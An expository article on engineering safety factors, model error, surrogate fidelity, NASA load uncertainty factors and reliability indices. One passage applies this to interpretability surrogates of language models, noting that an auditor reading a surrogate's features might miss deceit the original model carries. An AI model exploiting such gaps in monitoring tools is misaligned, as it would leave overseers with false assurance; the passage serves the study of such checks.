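# Safety factors and conservative margins as compensation for model error

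## Safety factors, margins and model error

A safety factor is a number greater than one by which an engineer multiplies a calculated load, or divides a calculated strength, before comparing the two. A safety margin is the distance between the predicted value of a quantity and the limit it must not cross. Engineers use both to allow for errors in their calculations. Builders have added spare strength by feel since antiquity, but Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates explicit numerical factors to the later nineteenth century, and notes that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Toxicologists adopted safety factors in the 1950s. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, regulators still commonly set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose that did not harm animals and dividing it by 100.

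### One hanger, described twice

Suppose a steel bar hangs from a beam and holds up a water tank. The bar has to carry a load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. Its strength is the force at which it breaks, which the engineer calculates by multiplying the area of the bar's cross-section by the stress at which the steel breaks. The bar is about 25 mm thick, with a cross-section of 500 square millimetres, and the steel breaks at 400 newtons per square millimetre, so the calculated strength is 200 kN.

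The hanger's strength of 200 kN is twice its load of 100 kN, so its safety factor is 2. Its safety margin is the difference between the two, 100 kN. For a single design, the choice between these descriptions hardly matters.

The difference between a factor and a margin matters when the size changes. A much bigger hanger that carries 1,000 kN and breaks at 1,100 kN also has a margin of 100 kN, but its factor is only 1.1, and a load 15 percent heavier than expected would break it. The small hanger would survive the same percentage increase. A factor therefore suits errors that grow in proportion to the load, and a margin suits errors of a fixed size. Air traffic controllers, for example, use a margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

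The safety factor and the margin also depend on the limit, the value beyond which the engineer assumes failure or can no longer rule it out, so both are incomplete unless the limit is named. Breaking is one possible limit, but ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently well before it breaks. If that happens at 250 newtons per square millimetre, this hanger starts to stretch permanently at 125 kN, which gives it a factor of 1.25 and a margin of 25 kN against permanent stretching. Hansson makes the general point that different mechanisms of failure may call for different factors, such as one for permanent deformation and another for fatigue.

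"Factor of safety" and "margin of safety" each have two meanings. Ramsey (2019), in *Calculating Factors of Safety and Margins of Safety From Interaction Equations*, a NASA memorandum, complains that engineers use "factor of safety" both for the ratio of strength to load in a finished design and for the multiplier that a rule requires in advance. The hanger, which carries 100 kN and can bear 200 kN, has a ratio of 2. If the rule requires 1.5, the usual figure for aircraft, the engineer multiplies the load to get 150 kN, compares that with 200 kN, and passes the design. Aerospace engineers define the "margin of safety" as 200 divided by 150, minus one, or about 0.33, which is a pure number. In Hansson's usage, and in ordinary English, a margin is the difference between strength and load, which is a force.

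### Variability, wrong inputs and model error

The real hanger may not break at 200 kN, and the real load may not be 100 kN. The reasons fall into three kinds, which need very different remedies.

Variability is scatter that would remain even if the formula were perfect. If bars of the same grade from the same mill break at stresses from 370 to 430 newtons per square millimetre, hangers built to the same drawing will break at loads from 185 to 215 kN. The load might also vary between 80 and 110 kN as the water level in the tank rises and falls. With the weakest hanger and the heaviest load, the margin is 75 kN instead of 100. Measuring many bars tells the engineer how wide the scatter is, but to narrow it she has to buy more uniform steel.

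A calculation can use a sound formula but a wrong input value. For example, the drawing gives a bar's area as 500 square millimetres, but the contractor fitted a thinner bar of 450, so its actual strength is 180 kN. Measuring the bar with callipers reveals the mistake, and using the correct area fixes the calculation.

Model error is the difference between what the formula predicts and what the hanger does when every input is correct. "Area times breaking stress" holds only if the tank pulls exactly along the middle of the bar. If the bracket sits slightly off, so that the line of pull runs 2.5 mm to one side, the bar bends as well as stretches. For a round bar of diameter *d*, an offset *e* adds a bending stress along one edge of 8*e*/*d* times the stretching stress, here 0.8 times. The 100 kN load causes a stretching stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre and bending adds another 160,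 so the stress at that edge is 360 rather than the calculated 200.

Ramsey's memorandum has the rule for combining them. Tension and bending both act at right angles to the cross-section, so one can express each as a fraction of the breaking stress and add the fractions: 0.5 for tension plus 0.4 for bending makes 0.9. If both grow in step with the load, the safety factor is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. The margin has shrunk from 100 kN to 11 kN. (A ductile steel would yield at the overstressed edge and pass some of the stress inward, so a real bar might hold well beyond 111 kN. That is one more piece of physics that the one-line formula lacks.)

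Better input data would not reveal any of this. The engineer can weigh the tank to the gram, measure the bar with a micrometer and test a hundred samples of the steel, and the formula will still give 200 kN because it has no term for the offset. To find the error, she would have to load the actual hanger and compare the strain on its two sides, or suspect the bending and write a formula that includes the offset. In that formula the offset is an input, so a mistake about it would be an input error. Whether a mistake counts as model error or input error therefore depends on the model being used.

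Statisticians call model error "model discrepancy". The US National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines it as the gap that remains between a model and the real system when every input has its best possible value. Collecting more data can make estimates from such a model look more reliable than they are. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the example of a machine that turns effort into work, with a true efficiency of 0.65 at low effort. The analyst's model leaves out friction and treats work as a constant times effort. The analyst estimates the constant from measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. Eleven measurements give 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and ninety-one give 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at 0.565 and the stated uncertainty falls to zero, even though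 the true value is 0.65.

In O'Hagan's figures, the constant comes out at 0.605 with unlimited data from efforts below 2, and at 0.529 with unlimited data from efforts between 2 and 6. A real physical constant would not change with the range of the experiment, so the difference suggests that the model is wrong. Correcting the error is harder than spotting it. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, added an explicit term for the discrepancy to this kind of model. Predictions within the range of the data became correct, but the estimate of the constant was correct only when they also supplied realistic prior knowledge of what the discrepancy looked like.

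Model error also differs from variability in that it can affect every item built to the same design. The opening chapter of the Research Council's report compares two stockpiles of weapons. In one, a manufacturing flaw ruins a random tenth of the weapons. In the other, the design rests on speculative science, and there is a one in ten chance that the science is wrong and none of the weapons work. Any single weapon has the same chance of failing in both cases, but only in the second can the entire stockpile fail at once. Similarly, variation in the steel gives a builder a few weak hanger bars among many good ones, while an overlooked offset in the standard bracket weakens every hanger in the building.

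A model's error also depends on the object and the quantity being predicted. The same chapter uses a formula for falling objects that ignores air resistance. It works well for a bowling ball dropped from a tower but would work badly for a basketball. Even for a single part, a simulation may predict the average stress closely and the maximum stress poorly. For the hanger with the crooked bracket, the simple formula gives the exact average stress but not the maximum, and the bar breaks where the stress is highest.

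### Surrogates and their fidelity

A detailed simulation of a structure or an artery wall can run for hours or weeks, and an engineer who wants to know how the result varies may need thousands or millions of runs. Engineers usually turn to a surrogate, a model that is simpler or needs less computation and replaces another model or the real system. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The analyst runs the original model on a manageable set of inputs, fits a function to the results, and then evaluates that function instead of the original. The function may be a polynomial or, increasingly, a neural network.

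A surrogate of this kind may differ from the simulation it copies, and the simulation may differ from the real steel. A surrogate trained on the one-line hanger formula could match the formula exactly, but it would still lack the bending stress that the formula leaves out.

Fidelity is the word for how closely a surrogate matches what it stands for, and it has an average and a worst-case sense. Say a surrogate predicts the force in the hanger for 100 different arrangements of pipes and water levels. On 99 of them it is off by 0.1 kN. On the remaining one it predicts 100 kN and the true force is 150, an error of 50 kN. The average error is 0.599 kN:

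(99 × 0.1 + 1 × 50) / 100 = 0.599

The average error is about half a percent of the load, and most people would call the surrogate excellent. But the worst-case error is 50 kN, more than eighty times the average. Even the root-mean-square error, a common measure that gives large errors more weight, is only about 5 kN.

An engineer who sets her margin at ten times the average error adds 6 kN. This more than covers the error in 99 of the arrangements but falls 44 kN short for the hundredth. The hanger's existing margin of 100 kN would cover all of them, but she could know that only if she had tested the bad arrangement. Without it, her average and worst errors would both have been 0.1 kN. A fidelity figure is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs, and the worst error among a hundred tested inputs does not bound the error on untested ones.

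### Interpretable replacement networks

Researchers who try to understand language models also rely on surrogates, because the original is quick enough to run but hard to interpret. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates step by step. Within each layer, an attention part mixes information between the lists, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms each list separately. Many of the perceptron's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an observer cannot tell what the model is computing from which neurons are active. The common remedy is to train what *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls an interpretable replacement network. This network copies part of the model, either by reconstructing the lists of numbers at some layer (a sparse autoencoder) or by reproducing the perceptron's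 output from the same input (a transcoder). It has far more units than the part it copies, but training pushes all but a few of them to be inactive on any given text. A second language model then labels each unit, or feature, by summarising the texts that activate it, and people read the labels. The need for such copies is somewhat disputed, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the perceptron's own neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Copies are still widely used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists their fidelity among the field's open problems.

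One of the two joints disappears here, because the language model is itself the system whose behaviour is in question. Any difference between the copy and the original is therefore model error in the full sense. In a safety argument, a reasoned case that a system is safe enough to use, an auditor might read the active features of the copy, find nothing about pathogens or deceit, and approve. Everyone involved knows that the copy is imperfect, just as the engineer with the hanger knew that her formula was. She could keep a margin of 100 kN because she had a load and a breaking point, both in kilonewtons. A list of labelled features includes neither. When a safety argument relies on a stand-in known to be imperfect, can a margin compensate for the imperfection, and what quantity would the margin apply to?

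## Whether a safety factor covers errors in the model

The crooked bracket raised the highest stress in the hanger by 80 percent, an increase the engineer's formula did not account for. The bar held because she had given it a safety factor of 2. Engineers disagree about whether she was entitled to rely on the factor to cover this kind of error or was lucky that it did.

### What engineers expect the factor to cover

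In *Safety Factors*, Hansson lists five sources of failure that modern engineers use safety factors to guard against: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in design or calculation. The first two are variability, and the other three are what Hansson calls genuine uncertainty. No engineer knows the probability that her theory leaves something out, whereas in roulette, Hansson's example of the opposite case, the probability of every number is known. A textbook passage published by Taylor & Francis presents the same five sources as generally agreed in structural engineering. On this view, model error is one of the main reasons for using a safety factor.

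Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject that view for their own field. The three NASA structural engineers wrote the paper to correct misconceptions they had met among colleagues. The "limit load" is the highest load that engineers expect in service. They multiply it by the factor to get the "ultimate load", which the structure must carry without breaking. According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor covers accidental loads above the limit load, bending and twisting of the structure under such loads, and parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within the manufacturing tolerance. It does not cover errors in the structural analysis or model, poor design, variation in material strength, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes. If the spare strength happens to save a part with one of these faults, they regard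 that as good fortune. On their account, the factor covers only the first of Hansson's five sources.

Other NASA engineers have written almost the reverse. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) states that the factor covers uncertainties in structural analysis, and that its size depends on how accurately engineers understand and model the structure. The paper excludes uncertainty about external loads, which Zipay and colleagues list first. Ebner had earlier included both loads and analysis in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (1957), telling a NATO research meeting that the factor covered inaccuracies in the loads, the calculated or measured stresses, the materials and the dimensions of the parts.

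| Source of error | *Safety Factors* | Ebner | Raju and colleagues | Zipay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads higher than assumed | covered | covered | not covered | covered |
| Errors in calculating stress | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| Scatter in material strength | covered | covered | covered unless large | not covered |
| Variation in manufacture | not listed | covered | covered | covered within tolerance |

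NASA's practice does not settle whether a safety factor covers errors in the model. In an audit of several projects, Raju and colleagues found that engineers on the Space Shuttle's external tank used a factor of 1.25 for highly predictable loads, such as weight and steady thrust, and 1.4 for the rest, so the factor depended on how uncertain the load was. On the Swift space telescope, engineers used 1.4 for parts that had passed through strength tests and 2.0 for parts that they had only analysed. The extra 0.6 was almost certainly meant to cover errors in the analysis.

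Zipay and colleagues call the second practice unacceptable when engineers use it to justify skipping tests. They argue that a high factor cannot overcome a wrong understanding of the load paths, the routes by which force travels through a structure. Suppose the model shows that a brace carries no force when it actually carries 30 kN. Doubling the factor would add nothing to the brace, because any multiple of zero is zero. A multiplier can compensate for a quantity that the model underestimates by some percentage, but not for one it misses completely.

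Part of the disagreement is about which errors the factor should be counted against. Extra steel resists an unexpected load and a miscalculated stress equally well, whichever the engineer added it for, but margin used up by one error is not available for the other. If an engineer sizes a hanger to a factor of exactly 1.5, the real load is 20 percent higher than expected, and the stress under any given load is 25 percent higher than calculated, the two errors multiply to 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 and the bar is about to break. With that error in the stress, the factor covers loads only up to 20 percent above the limit, rather than 50 percent. Zipay and colleagues do not count on the factor to cover analysis errors, which leaves all of it available for loads.

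For Zipay and colleagues, the safety factor does not cover errors in calculating what a given load does to the structure, but they do not exclude every kind of model error. Their list of cases in which a spacecraft experienced more than its limit load includes gusts, a failed parachute and the first Space Shuttle flight. On that flight, the pressure wave from the booster rockets came at a higher frequency than engineers had predicted. It matched the Orbiter's natural bending frequency, and a strut buckled. The cause was a wrong prediction of the load, which is also a model error.

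### How aircraft came to have a factor of 1.5

Nobody derived the figure of 1.5 from a list of errors, so we can't look up which errors it was meant to cover. The fullest history, which Zipay and colleagues recommend, is *Factor of Safety* (1978), by the US Air Force engineers Muller and Schmid.

In the 1920s, American designers used a single design load for each type of aircraft, which was the load it had to bear without breaking, as a multiple of its weight. Engineers generally took this to include a safety factor of 2, so that it was twice the largest load likely in flight. But no rule kept pilots to half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter designed for 8.5 times its weight, and his instruments recorded a load of 7.8 times its weight. The actual safety factor for that manoeuvre was 8.5 / 7.8, or about 1.09.

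The Army Air Corps first adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, and only for the tail. Its engineers calculated the load needed to keep the aircraft balanced and added 50 percent. In flight tests of a fighter, the PW-9, researchers then measured tail loads of about two-thirds of the design values. One report on the tests assumed that a factor of 2 was necessary and concluded that the design loads should be raised. A second report used the same measurements but assumed a factor of 1.5, and found the existing requirement reasonable. Muller and Schmid point out that the PW-9 also reached a load of 9 times its weight against a design value of 12, which would have supported a factor of 1.33. They conclude that neither 2.0 nor 1.5 had statistical support.

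The factor of 1.5 was chosen from experience. Pilots were regularly taking aircraft to two-thirds of the design load or beyond, and the structures showed no damage. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, favoured 1.5 because it permitted higher loads in flight than a factor of 2 would and did not penalise aircraft that were already flying. In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement for the structure as a whole. A. Epstein, who prepared its structural specification, later described the number as an opinion about what was representative of service flying. Modlin and Zipay (2014) likewise report in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* that the number had no statistical basis, but that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. US law (14 CFR 25.303) now requires designers of transport aircraft to multiply the prescribed limit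 loads by 1.5 unless another provision applies.

Published stress figures contradict a decades-old story, repeated by Raju and colleagues, that the safety factor of 1.5 came from the ratio of breaking stress to yield stress in 17ST, the common aluminium alloy of the time. Muller and Schmid give those stresses as 55,000 and 32,000 pounds per square inch, a ratio of 1.7. A newer alloy, 24ST, did have a ratio of about 1.5, but it came into use after the Air Corps had chosen that factor for tails.

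Britain kept a safety factor of 2.0 until 1936, and Germany moved between 2.0 and 1.8. Ebner showed that American aircraft were often no weaker despite their lower factor of 1.5, because the American rules started from different loads. For a very heavy aircraft, American designers took a limit load of 2.5 times the weight and multiplied it by 1.5, which gives 3.75. German designers took 2.0 and multiplied it by 1.8, which gives 3.6. An engineer can therefore learn little from a safety factor without knowing how to calculate the load it multiplies.

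The safety factor of 1.4 used for spacecraft has an even narrower origin. According to Zipay and colleagues, Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20 space plane, mainly to save weight. They paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against yielding and did not intend anyone to use the 1.4 alone. NASA's programmes adopted the 1.4 and lowered the second factor to 1.0, but added other safeguards, such as adjusting the rocket's flight path on launch day to reduce its loads. In 1996, engineers from all the NASA centres wrote 1.4 into a common standard, based on what they called consensus judgment.

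### Cover that nobody planned

Zipay and colleagues argue that the factor existed long before digital computers and finite element codes, the programs that divide a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculate the stress in each. They conclude that no part of it can be there to correct the errors of such tools. They are right about those tools, but hand calculations also had errors, and some engineers said at the time that the factor was partly meant to cover them. The second report on the PW-9 described the 50 percent as an allowance for imperfect materials, "approximations of analysis" and poor knowledge of the loads. When a senior Air Corps engineer considered lowering the factor in 1939, a colleague dissuaded him with a list of uncertainties that included "inaccuracies in stress analysis". Both statements are in Muller and Schmid.

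The factor would have covered some model error even if nobody had mentioned such error. Engineers in the 1930s kept 1.5 because aircraft designed by the methods of the day survived. Those methods were crude. Modlin and Zipay note that early designers spread the load over the wing and tail without considering aerodynamics. Each flight therefore tested the load assumptions, stress formulas, metal and riveting together. If the formulas had regularly understated the stress by 60 percent, wings would have come off at loads that pilots often reached, and the engineers would have had to raise the factor or change the formulas. The aircraft's survival showed that 1.5 was enough to cover the usual errors combined, but not how much of the factor each kind of error used up.

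This sort of cover can disappear while the calculated safety factor stays the same. Suppose the old formula for a joint overstates the stress by 20 percent. A joint with a calculated factor of 1.5 then has a true factor of 1.8, and its good service record was achieved with that larger margin. A new computer model gets the stress right, so the designer removes metal until the calculated factor is 1.5 again. The new joint is a sixth weaker than the joints with the good service record. Something similar happens in practice. Raju and colleagues report that when the Space Shuttle had to carry higher loads, engineers could sometimes find extra capability in the Orbiter by modelling it in more detail or removing conservative assumptions from the analysis. This is legitimate if the new model is right, but it leaves less strength in reserve if the model is wrong.

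New materials can also make an old safety factor inadequate. Ebner describes endurance tests by the German engineer Ernst Gassner on aluminium alloys of different strengths. With a stronger alloy, a designer can keep the factor at 1.5 and use less metal, which puts the metal under higher stress. But in Gassner's tests, the stress that a typical part could withstand over its service life stayed at about 34,000 pounds per square inch, however strong the alloy was in a single pull. To last as long as required, a part in the high-strength alloy 75S-T5 needed a factor of about 2.3. The factor of 1.5 had given enough protection against fatigue only because the older alloys were too weak for designers to use them at such high stresses.

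Engineers can also apply a factor outside the conditions that justified it. Early in the Shuttle programme, they agreed to accept a factor of 2.0, without further tests, for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed tests at their ultimate load. Zipay and colleagues trace how this factor and similar ones from other projects often became the default for structures that nobody had tested at all. Engineers had test evidence that they understood the load paths in the original payloads, but not in the later structures.

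In *Multidisciplinary Dynamic Testing Challenges in Validating the NASA Artemis Architecture*, a presentation on NASA's Moon programme, Sills (2020) extends the point to composites and 3D-printed metal. The inherited factors came from experience with materials like aluminium, and in Sills's judgement they "have no technical foundation" for the new technologies and may not be conservative. A factor's past success is evidence about the methods and materials it was used with, so when either changes, an engineer has to show again that the factor is large enough.

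### A separate factor for the model

NASA uses a separate multiplier for one kind of model error. During launch, a rocket shakes the spacecraft it carries, and the spacecraft's flexibility changes the shaking, so engineers calculate the loads by joining computer models of the two and running them together. An error in the modelled stiffness of the spacecraft therefore causes an error in the calculated load. Under NASA's *Load Analyses of Spacecraft and Payloads* (NASA-STD-5002B, 2026), engineers multiply the calculated load by a model uncertainty factor, which they reduce as the design matures and tests improve confidence in the model.

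They do this in at least three rounds of analysis. In the table, the calculated load is 100 kN each time, and the last column shows the strength the part needs after the engineer also applies the spacecraft safety factor of 1.4.

| Round of analysis | State of the spacecraft model | Model uncertainty factor | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | untested, and the design may change | 1.4 to 1.5 | 196 to 210 kN |
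| Final design | untested | 1.2 to 1.25 | 168 to 175 kN |
| Verification | validated by tests | 1.1 | 154 kN |

At the top of the early range, the required strength is 100 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 210 kN. After validation, it is 100 × 1.1 × 1.4 = 154 kN. The engineer can now provide 56 kN less strength, partly because the design has stopped changing and partly because she has tested the model.

She can seldom turn all of that into a weight saving, because the structure is already built by the time the tests are complete. The shrinking factor also leaves room for the calculated load to rise from one round of analysis to the next. If the first analysis gives 100 kN and the factor is 1.5, the engineer designs for 150 kN before applying the safety factor. The calculated load can then rise to 120 kN in the second round, with a factor of 1.25, and to 136 kN in the third, with a factor of 1.1, without raising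 the design load above 150 kN. NASA notes that for this reason the design load often does not increase, even though the calculated loads differ.

The reduction to 1.1 depends mainly on a vibration test. Every structure has natural frequencies at which it vibrates most readily, and at each one it moves in a characteristic pattern, or mode shape. Engineers shake the real spacecraft, measure both, and compare them with the model. For the important modes, the measured and calculated frequencies must agree within 5 percent. To compare the shapes, the engineers calculate

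φ<sub>test</sub><sup>T</sup> *M* φ<sub>model</sub>

where each φ is a list of how far the measured points move and *M* describes how the mass is distributed. With suitable scaling, the result is 1 (ignoring its sign) for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. NASA requires at least 0.9 between each measured shape and its counterpart in the model, and less than 0.1 between that shape and every other important one.

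An example with two equal masses shows why both numbers matter. Say the model predicts that they move by 0.6 and 0.8 in the first mode, and by 0.8 and −0.6 in the second. In the test, the first mode is 0.8 and 0.6. Its match with the predicted first mode is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, which passes, but its match with the second is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, which fails. The measured mode is a mix of the two predicted patterns, and the first mass moves a third further than predicted.

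An analyst whose model fails the validation criteria can adjust it, but only in ways consistent with the drawings and the hardware as built. Without that rule, she could tune a stiffness until the frequencies matched and still have the wrong physics, much as O'Hagan's analyst could fit a constant to a machine while ignoring its friction. If the model still doesn't meet the criteria, she has to assess how its uncertainty affects the critical loads. When the responsible technical authority judges the validation inadequate, the factor must stay above 1.1.

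The uncertainty factor rarely falls to 1.0, even after a good test. NASA's *Flight Loads Analysis as a Spacecraft Design Tool* (1996) allowed a reduction to 1.0 as confidence in the model grew. Under the stricter 2026 guidance, most test programmes do not justify 1.0, because that value would imply that the model matches the structure in every aspect of its vibration. NASA also warns engineers never to substitute the uncertainty factor for the safety factor or for verifying the model. The two factors account for different things, so engineers multiply by both.

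A flat multiplier is a blunt way to handle model error because it raises the load on every part by the same factor. NASA's engineers can also shift the spacecraft's natural frequencies in the model, for example by 15 percent up and down, and design for the worst load that results. This raises the load only on parts sensitive to the frequencies and shows which parts those are. This method works because the engineers already know which property of the model is doubtful.

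The uncertainty factor resolves only part of the disagreement about the safety factor, because it applies to the calculated load and doesn't cover errors in the later step from load to stress. The hanger's engineer made an error in that step because the bracket was crooked. For such errors, Zipay and colleagues rely on competent analysis and structural tests. They would also like engineers to stop routinely using arbitrary uncertainty factors, because these add weight at the start that is very hard to remove later. Sills similarly complains that separate teams apply their factors one after another, so the conservatism accumulates.

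The uncertainty factor has the same weakness as the 1.5. By NASA's definition, its size comes from past experience rather than data. Much of that experience dates from programmes that tested whole vehicles, and Sills warns that the factors lose their basis when engineers test only the separate elements. The 2020 plan for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, included no static or vibration test of the complete vehicle in its liftoff or boost configuration, and the vehicle's first test while free of the ground would be its first flight.

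## Reliability-based design and the case for replacing safety factors

The aircraft factor of 1.5 and NASA's model uncertainty factor both came from experience, and an engineer cannot tell from either how likely a part is to break. In reliability-based design, the engineer instead chooses an acceptable probability of failure and calculates how strong the part must be to achieve it. An early statement of this method, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, argued that reliability-based design should replace the safety factor altogether, because the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio does too, and any single value of that ratio only marks where its distribution lies.

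### The reliability index

The method treats the strength *R* and the load *S* as random variables, and the part fails when *R* is less than *S*. Each variable has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures its typical distance from the mean. The margin *R* − *S* is then random as well. Its mean is μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub> and, if strength and load are independent, its standard deviation is √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²). The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

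β = (μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>) / √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²)

If strength and load follow normal distributions, so does the margin, and the probability of failure is Φ(−β). Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. A β of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 44, a β of 3 to about 1 in 740, and a β of 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

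Reliability engineers' main complaint about safety factors is that two designs with the same factor can have very different chances of failure. The hanger that carries 100 kN and breaks at 200 kN has a safety factor of 2, however much its load and strength vary. If the standard deviation is 7.5 kN for the strength and 10 kN for the load, the combined standard deviation is 12.5 kN and β is 100 / 12.5 = 8. If the standard deviations are instead 40 and 20 kN, β is only 2.24, and about one hanger in 80 will fail.

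A β of 8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is implausibly low for a steel bar. If the bracket is crooked, as in the earlier example, the bar's average strength is 111 kN instead of 200. Reducing the scatter in strength in proportion then gives a β of about 1.0 and a failure probability of 15 percent.

Normal distributions are awkward for strengths, because they allow negative values and because many errors multiply rather than add. Engineers therefore often assume that the logarithms of strength and load are normal, which makes the variables themselves lognormal. The part fails when ln *R* is less than ln *S*, so the index becomes

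β = ln(*m*<sub>R</sub> / *m*<sub>S</sub>) / √(ζ<sub>R</sub>² + ζ<sub>S</sub>²)

where *m* is a median and ζ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For modest scatter, ζ is close to the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a ζ of 0.10 means scatter of about 10 percent. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of medians that a target β requires:

*m*<sub>R</sub> / *m*<sub>S</sub> = exp(β √(ζ<sub>R</sub>² + ζ<sub>S</sub>²))

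This ratio is a safety factor, but the engineer has derived it from a reliability target. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) reports that the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use a β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures, or about 7 failures in 100,000. With a ζ of 0.10 for strength and 0.20 for load, the combined value is 0.224, and the required ratio is exp(3.8 × 0.224) = 2.34.

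Real structures have many more than two variables. The usual method converts each one to a standard normal variable, and a computer then searches for the shortest distance, again β, from the average state to the boundary of failure. Vrouwenvelder warns that the search may settle on a point that is only locally the closest, or become inaccurate where the boundary curves sharply, without the engineer noticing.

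### Model error as a variable

To include model error, engineers add a third variable, θ, the measured strength of a test specimen divided by the strength the formula predicted for it. Sykora and Holický (2012) cite a definition of θ as a random variable that accounts for effects the model neglects and simplifications in its mathematics.

Researchers estimate θ by loading specimens until they break. Suppose five beams fail at 1.10, 0.95, 1.20, 0.85 and 1.00 times their predicted strengths. The mean of θ is 1.02, so the formula is nearly right on average, and its coefficient of variation is 0.13. The researchers have to measure the material properties and dimensions of each specimen, since otherwise variation in the concrete would show up as error in the formula. They also have to leave out beams that didn't fail in the way the formula describes. If the formula predicts shear strength, for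 example, a beam that failed in bending shows only that its shear strength was at least as high as the load it carried.

The true strength is θ times the predicted strength, so in the lognormal form the scatter in θ simply joins the other two terms under the square root:

*m*<sub>R</sub> / *m*<sub>S</sub> = exp(β √(ζ<sub>R</sub>² + ζ<sub>S</sub>² + ζ<sub>θ</sub>²)) / *m*<sub>θ</sub>

Here *m*<sub>R</sub> is the median predicted strength. If the formula is right on average, *m*<sub>θ</sub> is 1. In the example, a ζ<sub>θ</sub> of 0.15 raises the required ratio from 2.34 to 2.78, and 0.30 raises it to 4.14. An engineer who overlooks a model error of 0.30 and keeps the ratio at 2.34 gets a β of 2.27 instead of 3.8. The failure probability rises roughly 160-fold, from about 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 85.

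Engineers predict some kinds of failure much better than others. The values of θ below come from *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023). The last column applies them to the example, after a small conversion from means to medians, and keeps the scatter at 0.10 for strength and 0.20 for load.

| Kind of failure | Mean of θ | Coefficient of variation of θ | Ratio needed for β = 3.8 |
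|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam in bending | 1.15 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Concrete beam in bending | 1.03 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| Masonry | 1.16 | 0.18 | 2.6 |
| Pile foundation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.2 |

Steel in bending needs a smaller ratio than the 2.34 that a perfect formula would require, because real beams are on average 15 percent stronger than predicted. The pile formula is right on average, but its errors for individual piles are so large that the engineer needs about 50 percent more strength than for the steel beam.

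Shear failure in concrete beams, which occurs along diagonal cracks near the supports, is harder still to predict. For beams with steel loops to resist shear, *Model uncertainty for shear resistance of reinforced concrete beams with shear reinforcement* (Sýkora, Holický and Krejsa, 2013) estimates the coefficient of variation of θ for the Eurocode formula at about 0.25. The mean of θ changes considerably with the amount of that steel. *Uncertainty in shear resistance of reinforced concrete beams with stirrups* (Krejsa, Holický and Sýkora, 2014) compares the Eurocode formula with the one in the fib Model Code 2010, an international model for concrete standards, and finds that both the mean and the scatter of θ depend on the formula. A value of θ therefore applies to one formula and one kind of failure, and an engineer who changes the formula needs a new value.

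Some of the apparent scatter in θ may be systematic. Jiang used 641 tests to calibrate eight formulas for the strength of the bond between concrete and glued-on fibre reinforcement. For four of them, θ varied systematically with the design inputs. Pooling the tests for such a formula gives an average error that is too pessimistic for some joints and too optimistic for others. Jiang fitted the systematic variation with a regression, used it to correct the formula, and treated only the remainder as random.

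### Partial factors

Engineers seldom calculate β when they design a structure. According to *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), probabilistic modelling became popular in the 1960s, but the profession considered it too complicated for everyday use and adopted a compromise. The engineer starts from characteristic values, which are fixed points in each variable's distribution. For strength, this is usually the value that 95 percent of specimens exceed. She divides the characteristic strength by one partial factor, multiplies each characteristic load by another, and checks that the resulting strength is at least as large as the resulting load. Specialists choose the factors beforehand so that designs that pass have about the intended β.

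The factors come from the design point, the most likely combination of values at which the part fails. In the lognormal example, each variable's share of the required ratio is

exp(β ζ<sub>i</sub>² / ζ)

where ζ<sub>i</sub> is the scatter of that variable and ζ is the combined scatter. The shares multiply to the full ratio.

| ζ of model error | Share for strength | Share for load | Share for model error | Full ratio |
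|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 1.76 | 1.37 | 2.78 |
| 0.30 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 2.49 | 4.14 |

The load's share falls from 1.97 to 1.50 as the model gets worse, although the load has not changed. When the formula is very uncertain, a typical failure combines a bad prediction with a fairly ordinary load. The right factor for one variable therefore depends on how uncertain all the others are. Code writers cannot print a different set of factors for every structure, so they average over a representative selection.

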